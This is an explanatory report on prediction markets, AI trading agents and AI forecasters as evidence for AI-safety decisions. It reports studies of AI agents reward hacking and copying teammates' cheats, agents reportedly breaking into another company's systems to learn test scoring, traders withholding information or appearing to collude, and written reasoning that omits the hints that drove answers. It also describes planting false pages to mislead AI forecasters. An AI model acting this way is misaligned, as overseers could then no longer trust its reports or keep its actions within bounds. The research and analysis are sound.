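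A rich trader could correct this. She could buy contracts on rejection from 68 up to just over 79, paying about 74 on average. Rejection would then win, and each contract would be worth 80. If she ran out of money before the price passed 79, she would get a refund. The critic says nobody can profit by trading against such a belief once it takes hold, but that seems true only of traders too small to change the decision. Whether the bias would last therefore depends on how much money sensible traders have compared with those who share the false belief, and nobody has measured this in a working futarchy.

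Hanson and his critics now agree that a conditional price is biased if the decision will draw on information that the price doesn't contain, and that making the decision at random removes the bias. They still disagree about how often real organisations could meet Hanson's conditions, and about whether the price of a rejected policy can be trusted when nobody loses money for getting it wrong. Dynomight would like to see more conditional markets, but would treat their prices like any other statistics collected without an experiment.

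### What happens in practice

The best-known working example is MetaDAO, a cryptocurrency organisation that uses the asset futarchy described earlier. According to Alea Research, anyone can trade in its markets, however few tokens they hold, and other projects, including Drift, use them for some of their decisions. MetaDAO hired Hanson as a paid adviser in February 2025, according to CoinDesk's *MetaDAO Hires Futarchy's Creator Robin Hanson as Adviser* (2025), so he now has a financial interest in futarchy.

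These markets do reject some proposals. One participant says that investors' offers to MetaDAO have failed because traders thought the money was worth less than the new tokens it would have had to issue. But nobody knows what the token would have been worth if MetaDAO had accepted those offers. No published comparison shows that organisations run this way make better decisions than others.

Such a comparison would need many decisions. Suppose a token's monthly returns have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points and a typical good proposal adds 2 per cent to its value. Even if an organisation adopted half of its approved proposals at random and rejected the rest, it would need about 3,500 proposals in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. A token is also an unusual thing to govern, because its price depends largely on confidence. Building a bronze bull would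 raise the token's value if it made traders more confident, but traders' confidence does not make an AI system safer.

Older conditional markets had the same problem with options that nobody tried. Before the 1996 US presidential election, prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets always implied that some other Republican would win a larger share of the vote than the party's nominee, Bob Dole. Hanson presents this as the kind of advice a party could use. But another candidate would probably have won the nomination only after proving more popular than expected, and traders would have allowed for that in their prices, so the party could not have gained the same votes just by picking him.

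In the mid-2000s the carmaker Ford ran internal markets on whether new features would interest customers if tested in market research. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that low and middling prices were too optimistic. Selection might explain this, because a trader who thought an in-car vacuum cleaner was silly could still reason that managers would pay to test it only if they saw some promise in it. But ordinary enthusiasm among Ford's employees would produce the same pattern. Ford also stopped settling the contracts on real results partway through, because the payouts would have revealed to employees which features it was testing and how customers had responded.

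## What changes when the traders are AI systems?

Most of the traders studied so far were people. Real prediction markets also have many software traders, some of which now run on language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Thousands of accounts may run on the same model, which makes it harder to tell how many separate judgements a price reflects.

### How much of the trading is automated?

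Nobody knows exactly which accounts are bots, so researchers guess from how often an account trades. Joshua Della Vedova, of the University of San Diego, classes a Polymarket wallet as a bot if it averages at least 50 trades on the days it is active or makes at least 1,000 trades in total. *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains* (Silverman, Popper and Patino) applied his definition to every wallet active since the start of 2025. The typical bot made 89 trades per active day, compared with 2.2 for other wallets. The most active accounts were a small share of the total but accounted for most of the trading volume.

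The Pew Research Center notes that Kalshi does not release comparable data on its users, but *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* sorts traders in Kalshi's election markets by activity. Those with more than 5,000 trades were 0.2 per cent of users and supplied 78.7 per cent of the dollar volume. Anyone who trades that often is either watching the market constantly or using an algorithm, so the figure is only a rough guide to automation.

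Other estimates are lower. An article published by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC puts the bots' share of volume on Polymarket at 45 per cent in hourly contracts and 31 per cent in daily and weekly ones. According to the same article, apps that let a person bet with one tap produce trades that look automated. Volume is also a poor measure because wash trading, in which users rapidly buy and sell the same contracts, inflates it. Columbia University researchers estimate that wash trading made up about a quarter of Polymarket's activity over three years (Beyoud, 2025).

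Most of these bots probably do little forecasting. Della Vedova found that ordinary traders picked the right outcome more often than bots, but lost money because they bought late and at bad prices. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* summarises his paper as showing that bots behave more like market makers. Heavy automation therefore doesn't mean that prices already reflect the judgement of AI systems. That could change quickly, since the US trading platform Robinhood announced in May 2026 that customers could connect their own AI agents to their accounts.

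### Can AI traders work out what the others know?

Galanis tested whether language models can pool private information by trading. Three AI traders took turns trading a contract on a company's profits in a market that used the logarithmic rule. The profits depended on whether sales in three countries had passed a target. Each trader knew part of the answer, and together they always knew all of it. The first wave, in January 2026, had 1,772 markets at four levels of difficulty and used eight models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

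| Level | The contract pays if sales passed the target in | What had happened | What each trader knew | Median final price of the correct outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | at least two countries | All three passed | One country's result | Almost 1 |
| Medium | all three countries | One missed | One country's result | Almost 1 |
| Hard | all three countries | All three passed | One country's result | 0.73 |
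| Very hard | exactly two countries | All three passed | The other two countries' results | 0.50 |

All four contracts are separable in Ostrovsky's sense, so in theory the price should reach the truth every time.

At the easy level, the first trader knows that sales passed the target in its own country. The contract then pays if sales also passed the target in at least one of the other two countries. The chance of that is 0.75, so the trader sets the price at 0.75. The second trader infers the first country's result from that price, knows that sales also passed the target in its own, and raises the price to 1.

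The very hard level requires the traders to learn from a price that doesn't move. The first trader sees that countries B and C passed. The contract then depends on country A, so the first trader sets the price at 0.50. It would have set the price at 0 if B and C had both missed, so the other traders learn from the 0.50 price that at least one of B and C passed. The second trader sees that A and C passed and leaves the price at 0.50. If C had missed, the second trader would have known that B passed and would have moved the price to 0 or 1. The third trader can therefore infer that C passed. It has seen that A and B passed, so it should cut the price to 0.

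Few of the AI traders managed this. Galanis compares them to people, who rarely get beyond two steps of reasoning about what others know.

In April 2026 he ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better at the first three levels, and solved every medium market. At the hardest level, the final price was within 0.1 of the truth in only 16.7 per cent of markets, compared with 18.7 per cent in January. The share of markets that were confidently wrong fell from 30.3 to 10.4 per cent, while the share that ended near 0.50 rose from 37.6 to 66 per cent. A price near 0.50 is safer for an official than a confident error, but the official still can't tell from it whether the traders know nothing or hold the whole answer between them. Stronger models released since April may do better.

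In half of the markets, the traders could also post public comments, but this made no detectable difference to accuracy. Galanis reports that the traders hoarded information in 99 per cent of these markets, which means only that their private notes were longer on average than their public comments (83.5 words against 40). The prompt asked for a private justification as well as a comment, so the difference in length is weak evidence of concealment.

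A better test used another AI model to judge whether each comment revealed, withheld or misstated what the trader knew. Traders concealed more when they had first read a summary of earlier results, but they don't seem to have been following a plan. A trader loses nothing by being honest on its last turn, yet the first two traders were no more open on their last turns than on earlier ones. Comments were more open in rounds three, six and nine, even when more rounds remained.

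### Ten traders who count as 1.4

Even if AI traders reason well about one another, they may all make the same mistakes. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, bet on which of two answers to a quiz question was correct. The correlation between the traders' errors was 0.70, where 0 would mean that one trader's mistakes were no guide to another's and 1 would mean that they always failed together.

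A formula from survey sampling converts this into an effective number of independent forecasters:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

For ten traders at ρ = 0.70, this is 10/(1 + 9 × 0.70) = 10/7.3, or about 1.4. Adding traders hardly helps, because the figure cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.43. In the experiment, markets with between 5 and 40 traders were right 66 to 70 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for a single copy.

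Using different models lowers the correlation somewhat. Begin and colleagues compared models of similar size from four families (Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GLM). The correlation between models from different families was about 0.40, so ten such traders count as about 2.2 independent ones. Giving copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, had a similar effect, cutting the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy.

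Much of the correlation seems to come from preference training, which adjusts a model towards answers that raters prefer. Begin and colleagues compared Tulu 3 models before and after this step. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the version with 70 billion parameters. The larger model's accuracy also rose, from 68 to 78 per cent, so preference training can improve individual traders while making the group less varied.

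Some traders were also told to work out the true answer and bet against it. When half the traders were adversaries, the market was right 59 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for agents that debated the question instead. When nine out of ten were adversaries, the market was right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for debate.

Begin and colleagues also describe adversaries that deter themselves. With two honest traders and eight adversaries, accuracy rose from 55 to 77 per cent when adversaries skipped their bets whenever the price of the true answer was above 0.65. But the researchers imposed this rule, which removes adversaries only from markets that already favour the true answer. A manipulator who wanted a false price would have no reason to follow the rule.

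The effective number is also less certain than the formula implies. All but one of the models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They answered questions designed to catch common misconceptions rather than forecasting future events, and models may share those misconceptions because they learned from similar text. Some questions are hard for everyone, and the experiment had no human crowd for comparison. Better models might share fewer errors when they research a live question, or more if they all find the same few articles.

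### Many accounts, one source

Shared errors make it harder to establish where a forecast came from. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes a cryptocurrency market in which customers funded 3,505 accounts with real money, all running on the same model, Qwen3-235B. If 3,505 such traders in a prediction market made errors as correlated as those of the Llama copies, they would count as about 1.4 independent forecasters. The true number might be higher, because customers gave their agents different instructions.

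An official looking at that market would see thousands of paying customers who agreed. Identity records would list thousands of owners, and an investigator might find that none had ever been in contact. When people copy an insider's bet, the insider's trade comes first, but traders that share a model can reach the same view at the same moment without seeing one another's bets, because the view comes from the model's training. If the model had learned a false claim about an AI company's safety record, the claim could look like the independent conclusion of thousands of people. The contract might also be about the company that trained the model.

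Abaluck's evaluators would have the same weakness, because they would all be built on leading models. If their errors had a correlation of 0.40, four evaluators would be equivalent to only about 1.8 independent ones. Begin and colleagues suggest that exchanges monitor the effective number of forecasters and consider requiring traders to disclose which model they use. Disclosure would at least let an official count the models behind a price.

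Mixing different models brings a different risk, which is price bubbles. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) put groups of six AI agents in a simulated market for an asset worth 60, whose price rose if they predicted it would. Repeated runs with the same mixture of models sometimes settled near 60 and sometimes produced bubbles, defined as prices above 300 for at least three periods. Advanced models priced the asset correctly when they traded only with each other, but they began to follow trends when other agents did, and could profit by exploiting weaker models. An event contract must eventually settle, which should limit such bubbles. The limit is weaker for a contract with ten years to run, because a trader can profit by predicting next week's price.

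### Are the traders colluding?

Two traders who know what a contract is worth can earn more if both hold back, because their orders then move the price less, but everyone else learns less from those orders. In Kyle's model, the orders of two informed traders remove about 67 per cent of the variance in the contract's value if they compete, but only about 53 per cent if they trade as a cartel would. In simulations, Dou, Goldstein and Ji found that AI traders could learn to hold back in this way, and described the result as collusion.

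*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) points out that a cartel lasts only if its members punish anyone who cheats. To test for this, Tran and Yu copied a running market, forced one trader in the copy to trade more aggressively, and checked whether its rival responded. They first tested simple learning programs like those in the earlier simulations. On a scale from competition to a full cartel, the programs' restraint was at 86 per cent, but the rival never responded, and the more aggressive trader made more money. Random price movements had made aggressive orders look unprofitable during training, so the programs had stopped trying them.

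Small language models trained against copies of themselves also made cartel-sized profits in one version of the market while completely ignoring each other. In a separate price-setting game, some trained models punished rivals and others earned the same profits without doing so, so no one could tell the two groups apart by profits alone.

The price loses the same information whether the traders collude or have merely learned to trade timidly. The difference matters to a regulator choosing a remedy, because penalties for collusion won't correct learned timidity. The regulator also can't run Tran and Yu's test from trading records, since it requires a working copy of each trader.

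AI traders often write down their reasons, but their actions may not match what they write. In Tran and Yu's experiments, most of the agents that wrote about starting price wars never started one. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, rank an agent's own explanation as the weakest kind of evidence, below records that the agent can't alter, such as those of an exchange or broker. They found no study that recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single trading decision. The US guidance on model risk issued in April 2026 does not cover such agents.

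### Cheating that spreads

AI agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another without planning to cooperate. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming tasks containing a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. In one experiment, 7 per cent of agents cheated when working alone, 4 per cent when they saw only honest work, and 94 per cent when they could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. The effect varied greatly between models, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the fault in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

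Catching cheats only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw the cheats still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one set of teams with a single cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after two. A warning was much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat.

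A prediction market could create similar conditions, because a trader that wins by manipulating an outcome gets paid, and on Polymarket anyone can inspect the winning wallet's trades. However, Vaid's agents wrote code rather than trading, and he planted the first cheat himself in most of his experiments. In his networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents observed on the second problem broke the rule.

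## What lies behind a single AI forecaster's number?

A forecast from one AI system should be easier to trace to its source than a forecast from a market. The operator can record which pages the system opened, ask for its reasons and run it again. But the number may still rest on something an official would not accept, such as a copied market price or a false web page, and the written reasons may not mention it.

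### From question to probability

Most AI forecasters are general-purpose language models inside a program that guides their research. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published in July 2026, the writer Scott Alexander described trying one made by the company FutureSearch. He asked how likely it was that the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes the system had read 16 websites and started three subagents, AI agents that each research part of the question. After five minutes it put the chance at 7 per cent, gave four main reasons and cited 212 sources. The forecast cost $8. A system from a rival company, Preseen, gave 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 per cent.

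Companies build these systems differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) outlines the one made by Cassi AI:

1. A model breaks the question into smaller ones and writes search queries.
2. The system retrieves up-to-date pages and discards those that are irrelevant or too old.
3. Several models each make a forecast.
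4. Another model reads their reasoning and produces the final probability.

Other systems replace the last step with the median of the separate forecasts. Metaculus has published the prompt its AI forecasters use for the third step. The model receives the question, the exact rules for settling it and a summary of the news. Before giving a probability, it must write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer.

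When one model summarises pages for another, the model that chooses the number may never see the originals, and the summary can repeat a false claim without its source. Combining forecasts can also hide a warning. If four runs give 5 per cent and a fifth, which found a document the others missed, gives 60 per cent, the median is still 5 per cent.

Nobody has established which steps make these systems accurate. Metaculus surveyed the people who built forecasters for its spring 2026 tournament and compared 33 features with the scores of about 42 systems. None had a clear link to accuracy after Metaculus corrected for the number of comparisons.

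### How accurate are they?

In September 2026, AI systems took the first two places in the Metaculus Cup, AFP reported. The contest is open to people and machines, and no AI had won it before. In July, Metaculus's forecasters had put the chance of an AI winning at 15 per cent. A Cup has only about 50 questions, so luck matters a good deal. Only two of the people who finished in the top ten in spring were there again midway through the summer.

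A more careful comparison ended in a statistical tie. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time. The professionals had led by 1.25 points in the spring and by about 20 a year before that. People still took the top four places in the individual ranking.

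Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports that the best AI systems scored 68.8 on ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, while superforecasters scored 68.9. Always answering 50 per cent would score 50, and always being certain and right would score 100. A forecaster would score 68.9 by giving a 68.9 per cent chance to everything that happened and 31.1 per cent to everything that didn't. The best AI systems therefore did about as well as superforecasters on this test, but both were far from perfect.

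The superforecasters made those forecasts in July 2024 and answered different questions from today's systems, so the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them. It acknowledges that this comparison becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas they normally work in teams and update their answers. Good Judgment sells human forecasting, but its objection is reasonable.

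Leaderboards also overstate the skill of their winners. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes a system that must answer many questions whose outcomes depend on the next US election. The system has the best chance of coming first if it assumes one candidate will win and answers every other question accordingly. Half the time, that assumption will be right and the system will score very well. When more than a hundred systems compete, the leader may simply be one that guessed correctly.

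### Rare and distant events

These results are weak evidence of whether an AI forecaster can judge the risk of a catastrophe. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of the quadratic penalty described earlier, so lower is better. Suppose a test has 50 questions with even odds and 50 about rare events that each have a 5 per cent chance. Paleka and colleagues calculate that a forecaster who foresaw every rare event perfectly, but knew nothing about the other questions, would score 0.125. A forecaster who knew only the 5 per cent chance for the rare events, but was moderately good at the even-odds questions, would score about 0.10 and rank higher.

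The score also adds only a small penalty for errors that would matter greatly to a regulator. A forecaster who says 5 per cent when the true chance is 1 per cent adds only 0.0016 to the expected penalty on that question. If a forecast of 3 per cent or more triggered a pause, the same error would stop a company's work.

The questions in Metaculus's spring tournament all settled within about five months. There is much less evidence on longer-term and stranger questions, and some of it is discouraging. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI did solve one. Events with a 5 per cent chance do happen, so the repeated underestimates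 are more worrying than that single miss. Some experts he spoke to doubt that there is a special problem with forecasting AI.

AI systems are also weak at conditional questions, the kind used in Abaluck's template. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully understand the condition. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI systems were still worse at these questions than top superforecasters, and would not guess how they compared with an average smart person. The institute is using the strategy game *Freeciv* to measure whether AI systems can also forecast what an action would cause. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and watch what happens, which no one can do with the release of an AI model.

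### Tests with the answers left in

Waiting for questions to settle takes months, so researchers often test AI forecasters on past events. They ask the system to forecast as if it were, say, January 2025, and try to keep later information from it. If later information gets through, the system can score well by looking up the answer or drawing on its training data instead of predicting.

Search engines let users ask for pages from before a given date, and many tests of AI forecasters have relied on that filter. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked the filter on about 390 settled questions, retrieving around 100 pages for each. For 41 per cent of the questions on Google and 55 per cent on DuckDuckGo, at least one page gave away the answer. One page, a database of missile launches first published in 2017, included launches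 up to 2023. Another was a 2016 article whose own text gave nothing away, but whose sidebar mentioned a missile launch in December 2023.

El Lahib and colleagues then gave different sets of pages to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and had it forecast 93 yes/no questions from 2025. For each question, the Google search had returned at least one page that revealed the answer.

| Pages the model received | Average number of pages | Brier score |
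|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.244 |
| Only pages without later information | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Only pages with strong hints or the answer | 4.8 | 0.108 |
| Only pages that revealed the answer | 2.6 | 0.129 |

A forecaster that always said 50 per cent would score 0.25, so without the leaks the model had almost no skill on these questions. With the leaks, it looked like an excellent forecaster. Newer systems are much better, but the same leaks would also make them look more accurate than they are.

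Better filters reduce leaks but do not stop them all. *OracleProto* (2026) sampled 10,000 search results that had passed its filter and found that 1.37 per cent still stated some fact from after the cutoff date. If leaks were spread evenly, a forecaster that read 50 such results would have about an even chance of seeing at least one leaked fact, although many of those facts would be irrelevant to its question.

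Even without a search engine, a model may have information from after its developer's stated knowledge cutoff. In August 2024, a version of GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues asked the model when President Biden had met President Xi in 2023, it answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When they told it that its knowledge ran to November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They could not rule out a lucky guess, because newspapers had already discussed a possible visit.

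The choice of question can also reveal the answer. Suppose a researcher in 2025 uses an old question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would not have turned 100 until 2026, so a forecaster that can tell the question has already been resolved can infer that the answer is no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one published test, and 10 per cent in another, allowed this kind of shortcut.

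### When the forecast is a copy of the price

An AI forecaster can often copy a market price on a live question, even though the answer doesn't exist yet and so can't leak. ForecastBench takes half its questions from forecasting sites and markets, and many entrants receive the price from ten days before the forecast is due. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) quotes ForecastBench's managers as saying that several models simply copy that price.

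*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, calculates how much seeing the market price improves a model's score. ForecastBench runs its own basic models on the same questions with and without the price. They scored 51.5 without it, barely better than always answering 50 per cent, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9, and 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better than that. The analysis gives more prominence to a finding that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the market, but that test used a later price that was not in the prompts.

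Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to showing they could improve on the market. The superforecasters had seen the prices too, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), which covers 25 rounds of ForecastBench, also concludes that the best general-purpose models contribute very little information of their own. It finds that superforecasters contributed much more, but they took part in only one round.

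A forecaster who wants to be accurate is right to take a good market price into account, but someone else may then mistakenly treat the forecast and the price as separate evidence. Suppose an official thinks an incident has a 5 per cent chance, then sees a market price of 0.20 and an AI forecast of 20 per cent. The official should put the chance at about 54 per cent if the two rest on different evidence of equal strength, but at only 20 per cent if the AI system copied the price.

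Markets and AI forecasters can also copy each other. The $5.29 bet described earlier, which raised the price of a catastrophe from 0.03 to 0.08, could lead an AI forecaster to estimate 8 per cent. Traders who saw that estimate would have less reason to push the price back down.

Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the AI systems in its tournaments to prevent copying, but the systems could still look for similar questions elsewhere. In Metaculus's spring survey, systems that did so tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.34), though this was one of the 33 links that could be due to chance.

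### False pages and forbidden files

A competitor who wanted to make an AI company look dangerous could publish an invented account of a failed safety test on three websites, paying only for the sites. An AI forecaster might find all three, and a summary might then cite several sources for the failure. Nobody earns money by correcting the sources an AI forecaster reads, whereas traders in a forecasting market can profit by correcting a manipulated price.

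The date on a page offers little protection against forgery. El Lahib and colleagues found a page marked as last updated in 2020 that mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. That was probably a mistake, but a forger could misdate a page deliberately. In their experiment, fewer than five pages on average were enough to transform the model's answers. A forger would usually find this harder, because those pages were true and the model saw nothing that contradicted them. But tournament results cannot show how well a system resists forgery if nobody was trying to deceive it.

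Abaluck's evaluators would read a company's own files. Outsiders could not easily plant anything there, but the company's staff could write reassuring memos for the evaluators to find. An audit confirming that the files were complete would not rule this out.

An AI forecaster might also obtain true information it had no right to see. In an August 2026 investigation, METR concluded that OpenAI agents had broken into another company's systems during a test, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. An AI forecaster rewarded only for accuracy could have a similar reason to look for confidential files that settle its question. If it found them, its forecasts would be very good, and officials would trust it more because of its record.

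### Do the written reasons match the real ones?

FutureSearch gave sensible reasons for its 7 per cent forecast: more than 200 viruses cause colds, people may not bother to use nasal sprays regularly, and the United States does not systematically count colds. A reader can check each reason, but cannot tell from the explanation whether these reasons produced the number.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers tested how far such explanations can be trusted. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's choice. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent. Both models are now old, and answering quiz questions is different from forecasting, but Tran and Yu's more recent trading agents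 also wrote about plans that they did not carry out.

For a forecaster, the hint might be a market price or a remembered outcome. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a way to look for remembered outcomes by splitting the written explanation into separate claims and working out when each became known. If a forecast supposedly made in January relies on something that happened in March, the system writes a new forecast using only claims known by January. According to the paper, telling a model to ignore later events doesn't work because models cannot reliably judge which of their own knowledge is too recent. The method can only examine claims that appear in the explanation, so it would miss a model that remembered the outcome but wrote a plausible argument from older facts.

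The way these systems are built makes it even harder to tell from an explanation how a forecast was produced. Metaculus prompts the model for a scenario in which the event happens and one in which it doesn't, so every explanation will contain both, whether or not they affected the number. If the final forecast is the median of several runs, no single run's explanation describes how it was produced.

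People's explanations are also imperfect, and an official may reasonably want to read the AI system's explanation to find facts and arguments. But the official should check its claims and look elsewhere for evidence of what produced the forecast.

### Checks that a market cannot offer

An operator can rerun an AI forecaster with the influence of one newspaper article mostly removed, which nobody can do with the traders in a market.

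The first requirement is a record of what the system read. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) presents a test for AI trading agents that logs and timestamps every message, agent request and result, so that researchers can replay the run exactly. A similar log for a forecaster would show whether it had looked up a market price or opened a file it was not supposed to read. It would not show which of 212 sources mattered, what the model remembered from training, or where a source got its information. For example, a news article in the log might be based on a stolen document.

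To find out whether a source affected a forecast, the operator can remove it and run the forecaster again. ForecastBench's paired runs, a large test of this kind, showed that its basic models owed nearly all their skill on market questions to the market price. Testing a single forecast takes many runs because the same system gives slightly different answers each time. If its answers have a standard deviation of three percentage points, the operator would need about 35 runs with a source and 35 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a two-point effect. At $8 a run, this would cost $560. Testing all 212 sources one at a time would cost about $60,000 if the 35 runs with every source were reused. That is affordable for a decision to halt a company's research but not for routine forecasts.

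A removal test can miss the influence of a source that has a duplicate. If two websites carry the same false story, removing either one may leave the forecast at 12 per cent, but removing both would cut it to 4 per cent. The operator therefore needs to group pages that share an origin, which is hard when the origin is hidden. The test also cannot remove anything the model learned in training.

Both the log and the removal test work better with a frozen set of documents, meaning copies that the operator saved on a known date and that nobody can alter afterwards. Different systems can then forecast from identical evidence, and a reviewer can repeat the work a year later. But a frozen set keeps any false pages it already contained, and later knowledge can still influence the forecast if a current search engine chooses which saved pages to show. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan"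 and limited the results to pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only after the Covid-19 pandemic began.

Testing a forecaster only on questions that have not yet been settled rules out remembered and leaked answers, but the forecaster can still copy the market prices for those questions. This kind of testing is also slow, since ten-year forecasts take ten years to check. Publishing a forecast may also change the outcome.

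Finally, an operator can ask models from different developers and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Alexander asked about the chance of a US-China treaty to slow AI, verified by monitoring data centres, and got 1 per cent from FutureSearch and 2.2 per cent from Preseen. The second figure is more than twice the first, which would matter to anyone deciding how much to spend on preparing for such a treaty. Agreement is harder to interpret, because models from different families still share many errors and may have used the same pages.

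A well-planted story could pass all five checks. The log would list real web pages, the frozen set would preserve them, and removing one would leave the others. The question could be live, and every model could find the same story. To catch it, someone would have to trace the claim to its origin, for instance by asking the company for the results of the test that supposedly failed.

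## How should a decision-maker use a forecast of unknown origin?

Tracing a forecast to its source can take weeks, and an official may have to act sooner. She can ignore the forecast, follow it or give it partial weight. Experiments suggest that people choose badly among these options when they rely on instinct, so an agency should decide in advance how much weight to give such forecasts and which actions they can trigger.

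### Managers who distrusted a good price

In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) let students at the University of Exeter consult a prediction market and gave some of them reason to doubt it. Each of the 14 sessions had eight traders and four managers and ran for 14 rounds. In each round, one of three possible states was true. Half the traders learned that one of the other two states was false, and the rest learned that the other one was, so together they had enough information to identify the true one. They traded for two minutes in three contracts, one for each state, and only the contract on the true state paid out.

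The managers saw the price of every trade and then voted on a policy. The policy that matched the true state earned each of them 400 points, and either of the other two lost them 400. They could also vote for a safe option worth 100 points, which was the better choice for anyone less than 62.5 per cent sure of the state.

In 112 of the 196 rounds, two of the traders were manipulators, who earned 1,000 points if the managers adopted a policy the manipulators knew was wrong. In seven sessions the experimenters announced which rounds had manipulators. In the other seven, the managers and ordinary traders knew only that each round had a 50 per cent chance of including them.

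| Manipulators in the round | What the managers knew | True state had the highest price | Best policy adopted | Average points from following the price | Average points from managers' own votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | There were none | 93% | 93% | 343 | 312 |
| None | There might be some | 95% | 76% | 374 | 237 |
| Two | There were some | 75% | 59% | 180–230 | Under 100 |
| Two | There might be some | 68% | 43% | 130–175 | Under 100 |

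The last column is calculated as if each manager's vote had decided the policy. The ranges cover several rules, from always following the highest price to following it only when it was at least twice the next highest.

Suspicion alone did not make the highest price less reliable, but managers who suspected manipulation gave up more than a third of what they could have earned. Votes for the best policy fell from 87.5 to 71.4 per cent. This evidence is fairly good but not conclusive, because chance alone would produce so large a difference about 6.5 per cent of the time.

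When manipulators were present, the managers did worse than if they had ignored the market and taken the safe option every time. Caution can't explain this, because 21 to 30 per cent of their votes went to policies whose contracts had lower prices. In rounds with manipulators where the highest price was at least four times the next, the policy with the highest price was the right choice 25 times out of 28. The managers did not improve with practice.

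Real markets are harder to interpret than this one, in which the traders together always had enough information to work out the answer. Even here, in the rounds with manipulators, choosing the safe option would have beaten following the price in five of the 14 sessions. The observers in Deck and colleagues' experiment made the opposite mistake and followed prices that manipulators had made uninformative. Training may help. *Improving decisions with market information* (Dianat and Siemroth, 2021) found that managers in another laboratory market made better decisions when the organisers explained to participants how the market was meant to work.

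### Discounting a suspicious rise

Suppose the price of a contract on a serious AI incident rises overnight from 0.10 to 0.30, and an agency will pause the company's work if it puts the chance at 0.25 or more. If there is a 40 per cent chance that the rise carries no information, the agency's estimate should be

0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.22,

and the work continues.

This assumes that 0.10 was a fair estimate before the rise, that 0.30 is right if the rise was informed, and that an uninformed rise leaves the chance at 0.10. The last assumption fails if the attack is evidence about the risk. For example, if a company pushes a price down because it has found a fault, the agency should raise its estimate.

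The price may also include a discount already. In Kyle's model, described earlier, the market maker allows for uninformed orders when setting the price. If real traders did the same, the price of 0.30 would be the best estimate, and discounting it again would repeat the mistake made by the managers in Choo and colleagues' study.

The agency could estimate the 40 per cent from past cases. If the event happened in 22 of 100 earlier markets where the price had risen from about 0.10 to 0.30, the share of empty rises would be (0.30 − 0.22)/(0.30 − 0.10), or 40 per cent. But with only 100 cases, the true frequency could plausibly be between 14 and 30 per cent, so the share could be between about zero and 80 per cent. The agency should pause if the share is below 25 per cent, but it would need roughly 730 similar cases to distinguish a share of 25 per cent from one of 40 per cent with much confidence,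 and markets on AI safety are unlikely to provide that many.

Otherwise the agency has to use judgement. It might first assume two empty rises for every three informed ones, which gives the same 40 per cent. If it then learned that one new account had caused the whole rise within ten minutes, and judged this pattern three times as common in attacks as in informed rises, the odds would become two to one in favour of an attack and the estimate would fall to 0.17. But an insider's trades can also follow this pattern.

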